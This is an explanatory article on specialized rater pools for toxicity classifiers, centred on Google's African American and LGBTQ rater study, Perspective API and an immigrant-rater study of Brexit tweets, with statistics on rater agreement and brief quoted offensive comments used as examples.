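# Specialized rater pools drawn from groups targeted by online harm

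## What a specialized rater pool is and why it was proposed

A specialized rater pool is a set of people researchers recruit to label text because they identify with a particular group, such as African Americans or LGBTQ people. Researchers use their labels to train and test toxicity classifiers, which are programs that detect abusive comments. The term comes from Google, where Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, compared such pools with the usual practice of choosing raters at random. They gave the same comments to African American, LGBTQ and control raters to test whether people from groups targeted by online abuse label comments about those groups differently from other people.

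Existing classifiers let some insults through and flagged harmless talk among members of the groups they were meant to protect. The proposal responded to both failures. It treated the raters as a possible cause because they supply the labels a classifier learns from.

### From raters' judgments to a classifier

A joint project of the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, shows the steps. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) wanted to find personal attacks among 63 million comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Only 0.9% of the 37,611 comments they drew at random were attacks, which was too few to learn from, so they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. At least ten paid workers on a crowdsourcing site read each comment and answered whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. To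 take part, a worker had to get at least 70% right on ten test questions whose answers the researchers had fixed beforehand.

Workers disagreed about most comments, so the researchers had to merge their judgments into one training label. Under a majority vote, a comment that seven of ten workers call an attack gets the same label as one that all ten call an attack. Under averaging, the first comment is labeled 0.7. A model trained on majority votes estimates the probability that most raters would call a comment an attack, while one trained on averages estimates the share of raters who would. Averaging worked better, even for predicting the majority's verdict. With the strongest model, it raised the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores rank attacks above other comments, from 95.90 to 96.59 out of 100.

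The model learned to predict the merged label from the text of a comment alone. Wulczyn and colleagues tested how well it could replace crowd workers and found it about as good as the pooled judgment of three. This test measures how closely the model reproduces the raters' answers. If the raters as a group misread some kind of text, a model that copies them will misread it too and be scored as correct.

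Jigsaw used labels of this kind to build Perspective API, a public service that scores comments for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the conversation. Crowd raters applied the same rating guidelines to 1.8 million forum comments for *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), the source of the widely used Civil Comments dataset. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and developers of language models used it to filter training text and grade the results. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

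Majority voting is still common. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 48 used the majority's answer as the gold label, the label treated as correct in training and testing. More than half gave no demographic information about their raters, and only seven reported the raters' prior experience.

### Missed insults and false alarms

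Some abuse contains no openly abusive words. *Latent Hatred* (2021) uses the term "implicit hate speech" for coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm or metaphor, that disparages a protected group. Wang and colleagues point to antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often accuse Jews of controlling the world without using a slur. A rater who has never met the accusation may see only an odd remark about politics, and if enough raters do, the gold label will be "harmless".

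The opposite error has the better documentation. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied African American English, a dialect common among African Americans though not all of them use it. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless. The researchers also trained a classifier of their own on some 25,000 tweets that crowd workers had labeled. It wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of the inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. (A program inferred the dialect from the words of each tweet, so these groups are approximate.)

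A small experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests that the raters were at least partly responsible for this. Workers rated 1,351 tweets, and some were told what dialect a tweet was probably in and that dialect could hint at the author's race. On a scale where 0 means inoffensive and 1 means offensive to someone, tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 among workers without this information, and the same tweets averaged 0.44 among workers who had it.

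Drag queens faced the same problem. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, ran the tweets of prominent American drag queens through Perspective and found that a significant number of the accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Linguists call much of the banter in these tweets "mock impoliteness", in which LGBTQ people trade friendly insults, partly as practice for coping with hostile ones. The dialect problem also persists. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a popular open model, toxic-bert, scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English.

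An operator cannot fix both errors by adjusting how readily the system flags comments. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, illustrate this with two sentences from a published test suite, "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights." A system that reacts to the word "queer" will score them alike, so a stricter setting removes the harmless second sentence and a looser one allows the abusive first. The system can learn the difference only from training labels that separate the two sentences, which requires a rater who recognizes it. Sabadin and colleagues conclude instead that systems should look at what a message does rather than which words it contains, and they do not propose different raters.

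The case against the raters is also incomplete for Perspective. Jigsaw never documented who its raters were, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude that outsiders therefore cannot establish whether the service over-flags the dialect because of who labeled the text, what instructions they had, or which comments they saw. The priming experiment makes the first explanation plausible but does not rule out the others.

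### The arithmetic of random recruitment

If it matters who the raters are, even a large, mixed crowd will, as a matter of simple probability, contain too few members of some groups to catch its own mistakes.

Goyal and colleagues give the African American share of the US population as 13.4% and the LGBTQ share as 4.5%. If five raters drawn independently from that population label each comment, the chance that at least one belongs to a group with population share p is 1 − (1 − p)^5. For African Americans, that is 1 − 0.866^5, or 51%. So no African American rater would read about half of all comments, including those about African Americans.

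To carry the vote, a group needs at least three of the five seats. The probability of this is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵, where p is the chance that any one seat goes to a member of the group. For African Americans, it is 2%.

| Group's share of population | Raters per comment | At least one member | A majority of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4% | 5 | 51% | 2% |
| 13.4% | 10 | 76% | under 0.1% |
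| 4.5% | 5 | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 4.5% | 10 | 37% | under 0.1% |

Hiring more raters makes it more likely that at least one is African American, but less likely that African American raters form a majority, because larger samples tend to match the population's proportions more closely. With ten raters, as in the Wikipedia project, such a majority almost never occurs. Averaging the ratings instead of taking a majority vote reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because one dissenting rater in five can move the label by at most 0.2.

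These figures describe when a group could settle a label alone. Other raters may agree with the group, in which case it doesn't need a majority. But real crowds do not mirror the population. Three quarters of the workers in the experiment by Sap and colleagues described themselves as white. A specialized pool removes the element of chance by drawing all its raters from one group.

### Identity, experience and expertise

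Before Google's researchers looked for raters other than ordinary crowd workers, Waseem (2016) compared crowd workers' labels for tweets with those of feminist and antiracist activists. The crowd workers labeled more of the text as hate speech than the activists did, which may surprise readers who expect people close to a problem to see more of it.

Later papers describe the result differently. Goyal and colleagues write that the amateurs were more likely to "mislabel" content as racist or sexist, which treats the activists' labels as correct. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, report only that the crowd workers were more likely to apply the label. The comparison supports the second wording, since it shows only that the two groups labeled differently. It doesn't show what about the activists produced the difference,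 because an antiracist activist may be at once a member of the group under attack, a past target of abuse and a student of the subject.

These are separate reasons for choosing a rater. Identity is what a person says they are, and it suits large projects because a recruiter can ask about it in one survey question. Goyal and colleagues note that activists are hard to find and expensive, and say they use crowd workers' identities and lived experiences as "a proxy for expertise".

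Lived experience is what has happened to a person, and people who share an identity need not share it. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in six languages, the researchers recorded how far their raters had been targets of toxic language. Of the 16 with an answer on record, 11 said not at all and two said extensively. Experience and identity can also have opposite effects on ratings. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, identifying as LGBTQ+ multiplied the odds that a participant would call a comment toxic by 1.64, all else equal. Regularly witnessing the abuse of others multiplied the odds by 0.78, perhaps because people grow used to it.

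Lived experience can lead a rater to give a post a harsher label in two ways. The rater may know something others do not, such as how to recognize a coded threat, or may agree with everyone about what the post means but mind it more and so have a lower threshold. The label alone does not show which is the case. *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study of lived experience in labeling, used posts that someone with direct experience would plausibly read differently in content or implication, "not merely more sensitively".

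Finally, expertise is knowledge gained through study or professional work, so people outside the targeted group can have it too. Training on expert labels does not guarantee a fair classifier. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier trained on such labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist at nearly twice the rate of white-aligned ones.

Some projects now select raters for several qualifications at once. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of online gender-based abuse from Africa and the Levant, cites the recommendation of Goyal and colleagues. The project recruited native speakers of a single gender through local civil society organizations. Two of them labeled the texts in each language, and an expert with a background in gendered disinformation research settled their disagreements. Combining these qualifications is a sensible way to get good labels, but it makes it hard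 to tell which of them made the labels good.

### What "better" can mean without a correct answer

Specialized pools are based on the claim that members of a targeted group (in-group raters) label harm to that group better than out-group raters do. This is hard to test because offensiveness often has no single right answer, as *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) points out. Researchers can't use a gold label to judge which raters are better when the dispute is over who should write that label.

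In place of a true value, researchers usually rely on agreement among raters. They often measure it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance; the Wikipedia raters reached 0.45. High agreement doesn't show that the ratings are right, since five people who all miss the same coded insult agree perfectly. Sachdeva and colleagues add that a high score today does not show that future raters would read the question in the same way. They describe differences between raters as differences in "sensitivity", a rater's readiness to judge a text harmful, rather than "bias", because bias implies deviation from a true value.

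Some of the material, though, raises questions of fact. Raters may need to know that "his ass" can simply mean "him" in a particular dialect, or whether a phrase's history links it to a conspiracy theory. In such cases "better" has its everyday meaning, and in-group raters have an advantage if they know the facts.

In other cases, whether a specialized pool is better depends on the raters' instructions. Wang and colleagues discuss a distinction between prescriptive guidelines, under which every rater applies one written standard, and descriptive guidelines, under which raters give their own views. Under a written standard, the better rater applies it more accurately, and that might be a well-trained outsider. When raters give their own views, nobody can be wrong, so a specialized pool is better only in that it reports the views of the people one wanted to hear from.

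Jigsaw's definition of toxicity seems to offer a test one could observe, which is whether a comment makes people leave. Hartmann and colleagues doubt that toxic comments drive people away, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. The definition also doesn't specify whose departure counts, and a remark that drives three gay readers out of a thread may keep thirty others arguing in it.

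Goyal and colleagues' case for specialized rater pools is partly moral. They want the people whom abuse is likely to target, and whom they consider best equipped to recognize it, to determine the ground truth. Experiments can check whether these raters are more accurate where there are facts to know, but measuring labels can't settle who has the right to decide. The moral argument also assumes that a group has a shared view, while *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) stresses that members of the same group often disagree.

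## Google's African American and LGBTQ rater pools

Goyal and colleagues picked African American and LGBTQ raters for their study because earlier work had shown that toxicity classifiers made repeated errors about both groups.

### Three pools and one set of comments

The researchers built three non-overlapping pools of American raters. One pool identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and the control pool as neither. The researchers asked for "African American" rather than "Black" raters because they hoped to reach speakers of African American English, the dialect that classifiers had been mishandling. A randomly chosen control pool would have been closer to ordinary practice, but it would have included some African American and LGBTQ raters and blurred the comparison. Because the study compares members with non-members, the gap it measures should be a little larger than the gap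 between a specialized pool and the mixed crowd a company would otherwise hire.

An outside company recruited the raters, all English speakers aged 18 to 35. Candidates answered 50 screening questions about toxicity and its subtypes, saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong, and had to score at least 75%. The company then selected the highest scorers. Google's researchers kept ambiguous examples about African Americans and LGBTQ people out of the test because marking one answer as correct would have influenced how raters judged the cases under study.

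Someone who was both African American and LGBTQ could join only one pool. The researchers asked the company to limit this overlap to one and a half times the population rate, so at most 20.1% of the LGBTQ pool could be African American and at most 6.75% of the African American pool could be LGBTQ. They don't give the size of each pool but mention "hundreds" of raters overall. The company said it paid the raters at least the minimum wage.

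The raters labeled 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments that ordinary crowdworkers had already labeled for Jigsaw. A third of them (8,500) mentioned African Americans, another third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. To limit the raters' exposure to abuse, the researchers took only 30% of the sample from comments that Perspective scored above 0.6.

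Among comments that mention a group, the sampling couldn't separate members talking to each other from outsiders talking about them. This is a weakness because the best-documented false alarms involve talk within a group, such as banter among drag queens or tweets in African American English. News comment sections probably contain much less of this talk. The rating form had a box for comments a rater could not understand, with "different dialect" listed as one possible reason. Goyal and colleagues recommend that future studies use text from the communities themselves.

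Five people from each pool rated every comment, giving 15 ratings per comment and 382,500 in all. They rated toxicity as "very toxic" (−2), "toxic" (−1), "I'm not sure" (0) or "not toxic" (1), so lower scores are harsher. They also answered yes, no or unsure to whether the comment contained an identity attack, an insult, profanity or a threat. The form defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise" likely to drive someone away, so a rater could mark a comment toxic without expecting anyone to leave. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this is looser than Jigsaw's public definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave.

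### Small differences on average

Goyal and colleagues compared the pools using odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Each ratio here divides the control pool's odds of applying a label by the specialized pool's, so a ratio below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label, and a ratio above 1 means it was more likely. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

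| Label | Control compared with LGBTQ pool | Control compared with African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.957 (0.939–0.976) | 0.986 (0.968–1.004) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 (0.886–0.925) | 0.942 (0.923–0.962) |
| Insult | 0.930 (0.912–0.948) | 1.066 (1.046–1.086) |
| Profanity | 0.957 (0.932–0.982) | 0.954 (0.930–0.978) |
| Threat | 0.820 (0.784–0.858) | 0.714 (0.684–0.745) |

These gaps are small. Suppose the LGBTQ pool calls 10% of comments identity attacks, which is odds of 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.905 gives odds of 0.1006 for the control pool, or a probability of 9.1%. The widest gap in the table is for threats, but threats are rare. If African American raters saw threats in 1% of comments, control raters would see them in about 0.7%.

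The LGBTQ pool was harsher than the control pool on all five labels. The African American pool was harsher on identity attacks, profanity and threats but more lenient on insults, and it did not differ significantly from the control pool on toxicity.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. One strict rater who labels hundreds of comments shifts hundreds of ratings in the same direction, so those ratings carry less information about the group than the same number from different people. Goyal and colleagues included rater and comment IDs in the model, but its overall test has three degrees of freedom, too few to adjust separately for hundreds of raters and 25,500 comments. The intervals are also about as wide as expected if each pool's 127,500 ratings had come from 127,500 different people. With properly widened intervals, the gap of 0.957 for toxicity might no longer be distinguishable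 from no gap.

The odds ratios also answer a broader question than the one the study began with, which concerned comments about the raters' own groups. They cover the whole dataset, so an LGBTQ rater's view of a comment about African Americans, or about neither group, counts as much as the same rater's view of a comment about gay people. If LGBTQ raters had judged only comments about LGBTQ people differently, the other two thirds of the sample would have diluted the effect. (Sachdeva and colleagues looked at raters' sensitivity to attacks on their own group directly, in a different corpus.)

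### Where the pools disagreed

Averages can also hide disagreement that runs in both directions. Mean toxicity scores differed from the control pool's by a point or more on 12.4% of comments for the African American pool and 12.5% for the LGBTQ pool. In both comparisons, the share was 8.5% for insults, about 6% for identity attacks, and under 1% for threats and profanity. Goyal and colleagues plotted the differences and found that the two pools were harsher than the control pool about as often as they were more lenient, so the differences largely cancelled out in the odds ratios.

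Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, show how merging ratings across comments can hide disagreement between groups of raters. In one of their simulations, two groups disagree about which of two comments is toxic. The groups are clearly split on each comment, but they look the same when the ratings for both comments are combined. They conclude that researchers should never merge ratings across comments when testing whether groups disagree.

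Of the comments on which the two pools' average ratings differed by at least a point, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those with identical averages. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for using specialized pools on comments that mention an identity. But they had built the dataset so that two thirds of the comments mentioned one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly above the sample's average. The 49% is further from that average, and may simply reflect bland remarks that mention no group and that everyone rated "not toxic".

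The control pool was harsher more often on the disputed comments. It judged 7.2% toxic, meaning that its average score for a comment was below zero, while the African American pool judged 4.5% toxic. In the LGBTQ comparison, the control pool judged 6.6% toxic and the LGBTQ pool judged 5.3% toxic.

The 7.2% and 4.5% appear to be shares of the whole dataset, since together they come close to the 12.4% of comments in dispute. They are together too low to be shares of the disputed comments alone. The scale stops at 1, so if two pools' averages differ by at least a point, the harsher average must be zero or lower, and nearly every disputed comment should count as toxic for one pool or the other. As shares of the dataset, the percentages mean that the control pool rated about 1,840 disputed comments toxic and the African American pool about 1,150. Goyal and colleagues caution that they did not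 test these differences for significance, but the pattern goes against the idea that members of targeted groups are simply quicker to take offense.

### What the disputed comments look like

One comment pointed out that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims white, and ended with "Jus' sayin'." All five African American raters called it toxic, and none of the five control raters did. Perspective scored it 0.38. The comment offends by implying that the killer's race explains something, though none of its wording is rude. Specialized pools are meant to catch insults like this that others miss.

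The opposite happened with the comment "In other words, he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist." Every control rater called it toxic and no African American rater did. The comment sarcastically mocks people who reserve the word "terrorist" for attackers with darker skin. A rater who takes it literally, or reacts to the mention of skin color, will mistake it for an attack on the people it defends.

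Other examples fit the theory less well. Four of five control raters marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, and no LGBTQ rater did. The sentence has no coded meaning that an outsider could miss, so the control raters may have reacted to the word "gay" or had in mind an argument that the sentence was answering. In another comment, the writer hoped that a parasite carried by cats would drive certain women to suicide. All five LGBTQ raters called it toxic, and no control rater did. Recognizing that as abuse doesn't require knowledge of LGBTQ life, and the control raters may have failed to follow a long, tangled sentence.

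Goyal and colleagues describe comments that the specialized pool rated more harshly as potential false negatives for a model trained only on control ratings, and comments it rated more leniently as potential false positives. This assumes that the specialized pool is right. The assumption is convincing for the remark about the killer's race, but the researchers chose examples whose themes matched the raters' identities from the 100 comments with the largest gaps. These examples can show that such cases exist, but not how common they are among the roughly 3,000 disputed comments in each comparison.

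Political views may also explain some of the gap. The author who sorted the most disputed comments found that many were political, and several of the published examples mock Republicans. One complains that the party tolerates insults to minorities but "draws the line on white women". All five control raters called it toxic, and no African American rater did. African American and LGBTQ Americans vote Democratic more often than other Americans, and people may be more forgiving of rudeness toward the other party. The regression included no measure of political views, so it cannot separate their effect from that of anything the raters learned by being targets of abuse.

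### Three classifiers

Differences between raters matter in practice only if the models trained on their labels also differ. Goyal and colleagues trained three versions of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, each on one pool's labels. Each comment's label was the share of the pool's five raters who called it toxic or very toxic. They tested the models on synthetic sentences designed to expose bias around identity terms, on the hate speech test suite HateCheck, and on a separate part of Civil Comments. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, so a model with a score of 0.792 ranks a randomly chosen harmful text above a randomly chosen harmless one 79.2% of the time.

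| Model | Synthetic sentences | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on control labels | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| Trained on LGBTQ labels | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| Trained on African American labels | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

The LGBTQ model beat the control model on the synthetic sentences and on HateCheck but was clearly worse on Civil Comments. The African American model scored slightly better than the control on Civil Comments, worse on HateCheck and practically the same on the synthetic sentences. Goyal and colleagues give one figure for each model and test set, with no range from repeated training runs, so it is hard to say which of these differences would remain if the models were retrained.

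It is also unclear how much a higher score shows about a model's quality. People outside the specialized pools labeled Civil Comments and HateCheck, so a model loses points if it learned from the LGBTQ raters to recognize something the original annotators missed. Goyal and colleagues raise this problem and suspect that the models now considered best would no longer rank highest if specialized pools relabeled the test sets. This could explain the LGBTQ model's poor result on Civil Comments, but it also means that the model's good result on HateCheck shows only that it agreed with HateCheck's annotators.

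Goyal and colleagues conclude that models trained on smaller datasets from specialized pools can outperform models trained on larger datasets from randomly assigned raters. The only result in the table that supports this is on HateCheck, where Perspective scored 0.664. But the model trained on control labels also beat Perspective there, by 0.082, so specialized raters can't be the whole reason. LGBTQ raters could account for only the 0.046 by which the model trained on their labels beat the control model. HateCheck tests for hate speech, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that a tool built to measure toxicity may not measure hate speech well.

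A narrower test measured false alarms by checking whether the model ranked toxic sentences without a given identity term above harmless sentences that contained it. A model that associates "gay" with toxicity does badly on this test. The control model did poorly on "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim". Training on LGBTQ labels improved the results for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly for "gay". Training on African American labels improved the results for "muslim" but worsened them for "gay" and "queer". A pool recruited from one targeted group can therefore increase false alarms about another, so a company that wants to protect several groups can't rely on raters from only one of them.

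The researchers also published comments on which the models differed most. The LGBTQ model gave 0.115 to a comment that supported "the LGBT cause" and objected to calling gay marriage a sin, and the control model gave it 0.520. The African American model gave 0.393 to a comment that recited homicide statistics by race, and the control model gave it 0.178. The specialized model seems more accurate in both cases, but less accurate on a third comment, which asked how gay people could show a "failure to love God" by doing what is natural for them. That comment reads as a defense of gay people, but the LGBTQ model scored it 0.733 and the control model 0.385.

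Few of these shifts would have changed how a website treated a comment. VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* reports that, according to Jigsaw, most Perspective customers set their threshold between 0.7 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.7 applied to the new models' scores, the homicide statistics and the defense of gay marriage would stay up under either model. The only published example that crosses that threshold is the defense of gay people, which the LGBTQ model scored at 0.733.

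### How much of the disagreement is chance?

With only five ratings from each pool, chance alone can produce a large gap between the pools' averages. Changing one vote from "toxic" to "not toxic" moves a five-person average by 0.4, so a gap of a full point requires the two pools to differ by at least three votes. If half of all potential raters, whatever their identity, would call a comment "toxic" and the other half "not toxic", two panels of five would differ by that much 11% of the time. If only one in five would call it toxic, they would do so 4% of the time. For one in every 512 evenly divided comments, all five raters in one panel would say "toxic" and all five in the other "not toxic" by chance.

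The observed figure was about 12%. Raters are not evenly divided on most comments, so simple votes like these would produce fewer large gaps than that. But "very toxic" ratings lower an average further, which would produce more. Chance could therefore account for a good part of the 12%, but the published figures don't show how much. Anyone with the dataset could estimate this by shuffling each comment's ratings between the pools and counting the large gaps that remain. Goyal and colleagues report no such test. They also had no second control pool, which would have shown how much ratings from two similar groups differ just because the groups contain different people.

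Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found the same difficulty in other datasets. They took comments with about five or six ratings each and tried every possible grouping of at least three raters. On some comments, even the group that agreed most was divided, so no trait of those raters could fully explain the disagreement. Their estimates became steadily more reliable as raters were added, but improved little beyond 20 per comment. They base that number mainly on two datasets of conversations with AI systems, the only ones they knew of with so many raters. If it applies to news comments, Google's three pools together had too few raters per comment.

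Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, provide the best evidence on chance in *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023). They first measured agreement within each pool using Krippendorff's alpha. For toxicity, it was 0.240 in the control pool, 0.268 in the LGBTQ pool and 0.202 in the African American pool, all far below the Wikipedia project's 0.45. For identity attacks, it was 0.182, 0.238 and 0.157. If belonging to a group gave people a shared understanding of abuse, one might expect them to agree with each other more than outsiders do. LGBTQ raters did, but African American raters agreed with each other less than the control raters did.

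Dutta and colleagues then measured agreement between raters from different pools and divided it by the agreement expected given how much raters disagreed within each pool. A result of 1 would mean that raters agree with members of the other pool as well as they do with members of their own. Agreement between the control and African American pools was 0.184, which gives a result of 0.184/√(0.240 × 0.202), or 0.836. The result was 0.818 for the control and LGBTQ pools and 0.800 for the African American and LGBTQ pools. Because the calculation allows for disagreement within each pool, the small panels alone can't explain results below 1. The pools therefore probably did differ, though not by much, and the two specialized pools were no closer to each other than to the control pool.

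Dutta and colleagues also compared all three pools with the crowd that first labeled the same comments for Civil Comments, which they date to 2017. That crowd can partly stand in for the missing second control pool.

| Pools compared | Agreement relative to agreement within the pools |
|---|---|
| Control and African American | 0.836 |
| Control and LGBTQ | 0.818 |
| African American and LGBTQ | 0.800 |
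| 2017 crowd and control | 0.648 |
| 2017 crowd and African American | 0.664 |
| 2017 crowd and LGBTQ | 0.570 |

The control pool's labels differed more from those of the 2017 crowd than from those of either specialized pool. Something other than the identities Google selected for, perhaps the screening test, the vendor's workforce or the years between the two projects, therefore had a larger effect on the labels. The 2017 crowd is an imperfect control, since several things changed at once and nobody recorded who was in it. But a company that replaced its ordinary raters with a specialized pool and saw its labels change could easily mistake an effect of the new recruitment for an effect of identity.

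Raters with experience in this kind of work also disagree. Dutta and colleagues asked ten people who had worked on subjective labeling tasks to rate 50 comments. Agreement on toxicity, measured by alpha, was 0.400 among the four with a year of experience and 0.269 among the six with five years or more.

Unlike noise, the screening test may have hidden some real differences between the pools. Google wrote the questions and the correct answers, showed candidates the reasoning behind each answer they missed, and hired those who matched its judgment best. An African American candidate whose idea of an insult differed from Google's was less likely to be hired. All three pools therefore began with people who had shown they could apply the same definition. A less selective test might have revealed larger gaps, but it would also have admitted more careless raters. The age limit narrowed the pools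 further by excluding anyone over 35.

The study is good evidence that the pools read some comments differently, though it is weak evidence of how many or why. Goyal and colleagues make the fairly modest recommendation that researchers whose data mention identity groups use specialized pools to check whether opinions differ. They also acknowledge that members of a marginalized group can be biased against their own community.

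### Later use and the end of Perspective

Goyal and colleagues published the ratings in the hope that others would repeat and extend their analysis. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, lists the dataset among the available resources. For *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024), researchers added it to Civil Comments because they needed comments with at least ten ratings to model how much people disagree. They valued the number and variety of its ratings. Among these later works, only the one by Dutta and colleagues compares the pools with one another.

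Shortly before the study came out, Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw, one of its authors, told VentureBeat that the team was still working out how to bring the pools' ratings into Perspective. It could average the ratings of different groups or use one group's ratings alone for content related to that group.

How the pools are weighted makes a large difference to a comment's training label. For example, the sarcastic remark about who gets called a terrorist was rated toxic by all the control raters and none of the African American raters. A plain average of the two pools gives it a label of 0.5. If Google weighted them by the African American share of the population, 13.4%, the label would be 0.87, close to the 1 that the control pool alone would give. Using only the African American pool makes it 0. That option gives the targeted group the most influence, but it requires a reliable way to decide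 whom a comment concerns and a rule for comments that concern two groups.

There is no public sign that Google used either option in Perspective, though outsiders couldn't easily have noticed if it had. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update and offered no way to request a particular version. They cite a study that rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version and found that 49% fewer were labeled toxic. Such a change could come from new raters, new text or a new model, and users couldn't tell which. The Perspective scores that Goyal and colleagues published therefore describe only the version they used.

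Nobody will be able to repeat that comparison after the end of December, when Perspective closes. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February and is offering no direct help with moving to another service. It says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets and asked Jigsaw to release its models and rating guidelines. They want the developers of any successor to publish who the raters were, define toxicity with the communities affected, and record disagreements between groups instead of averaging their ratings. No existing classifier meets all their requirements. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on the datasets from Jigsaw's public competitions, including Civil Comments with the labels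 from its original crowd raters.

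## Immigrant raters and separate gold labels for hate speech

A developer can give each group of raters its own gold labels and train a separate classifier on each set, instead of averaging the groups' ratings. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021) tried this in *Whose Opinions Matter?*, a year before Google's study, using tweets about Brexit that both immigrants and a control group had rated.

### Six volunteers and 1,120 tweets

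The researchers started with about five million tweets with the hashtag #Brexit from the last days of June 2016, around the referendum. They kept those containing one of several slurs or a word such as "immigrant", "Muslim" or "deport". They then removed duplicates and drew 1,120 tweets at random.

Six people rated every tweet, three from a target group and three from a control group. The target group were first- or second-generation immigrants and students who had come to Europe and the UK from developing countries, all of Muslim background. The control group were researchers with a Western background and experience in labeling text. Akhtar and colleagues describe all six as volunteers but don't explain how they found them.

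The raters decided whether each tweet was hate speech and whether it was aggressive, offensive or stereotyping. They received training and written guidelines, which appear in Akhtar's doctoral thesis, *Perspective-aware Models for Hate Speech Detection towards Vulnerable Communities*. A tweet counted as hate speech if it was about immigrants or Muslims and its writer meant to spread, incite, promote or justify hatred or violence against them. In principle, then, the raters were applying a shared rule and not simply giving their own views.

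They applied it very differently. The six raters unanimously called only 13 tweets hateful. The groups split completely on 62 others, always with the three immigrant raters saying "hateful" and the three control raters saying "not hateful". Agreement between two raters from the same group ranged from 0.41 to 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between raters from different groups, it was at most 0.28.

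One of the 62 tweets called a refugee a "raping murdering savage". The insult is explicit, so the control raters can't have missed it. Akhtar suspects that they found tweets like this offensive but not hateful. The groups split completely on both questions for only 13 tweets, which fits this explanation. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about where hate speech begins. The guidelines list denigrating insults as an example of hate speech, so the immigrant raters arguably followed them more closely here.

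The closest case to a split in the other direction was a tweet that proposed boosting British exports by deporting Anna Soubry, a member of Parliament. Two control raters called it hateful, and no immigrant rater did. The guidelines covered only hatred of immigrants and Muslims, so the immigrant raters again have the better case.

### Measuring polarization

Akhtar and colleagues use a polarization index, or P-index, to measure disagreement along group lines, which an ordinary agreement score does not distinguish from other disagreement. The index is high when each group agrees internally but the two groups give different answers.

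The first step is to measure agreement within any set of votes. They take the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the votes are from an even split, and divide it by the number of votes. For yes-or-no votes, this simplifies to

a = ((yes − no) / (yes + no))²

A unanimous set scores 1 and an evenly divided one scores 0. (The published formula subtracts the result from 1, but the worked examples beside it fit only the version given here.) If a₁ and a₂ are the agreement within each group and a is the agreement among all the raters together, then

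P = ½ (a₁ + a₂) × (1 − a)

In an invented example, all three immigrant raters and one of the three control raters call the tweet "Another boatload today, and guess who pays for the hotel" hateful. Agreement is 1 in the immigrant group and (−1/3)², or 0.11, in the control group. Among all six raters, who split four to two, it is (2/6)², also 0.11. The index is therefore ½ × (1 + 0.11) × (1 − 0.11), or 0.49.

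If the lone control rater changed their vote, the index would rise to 1. If the tweet instead got two "hateful" votes from immigrants and one from a control rater, the overall vote would still be three to three, but the index would be only 0.11.

The average for hate speech was 0.14. There are ten ways to split six people into two groups of three, and the other nine gave averages between 0.06 and 0.09, so the split between immigrants and controls was the main division among these raters. But if background made no difference, that split would still rank first one time in ten by chance, so no result on this test could meet the usual standard of one in twenty with only six raters. For stereotypes, another split scored slightly higher than the one between immigrants and controls, because one control rater agreed more with the immigrants than with the other controls.

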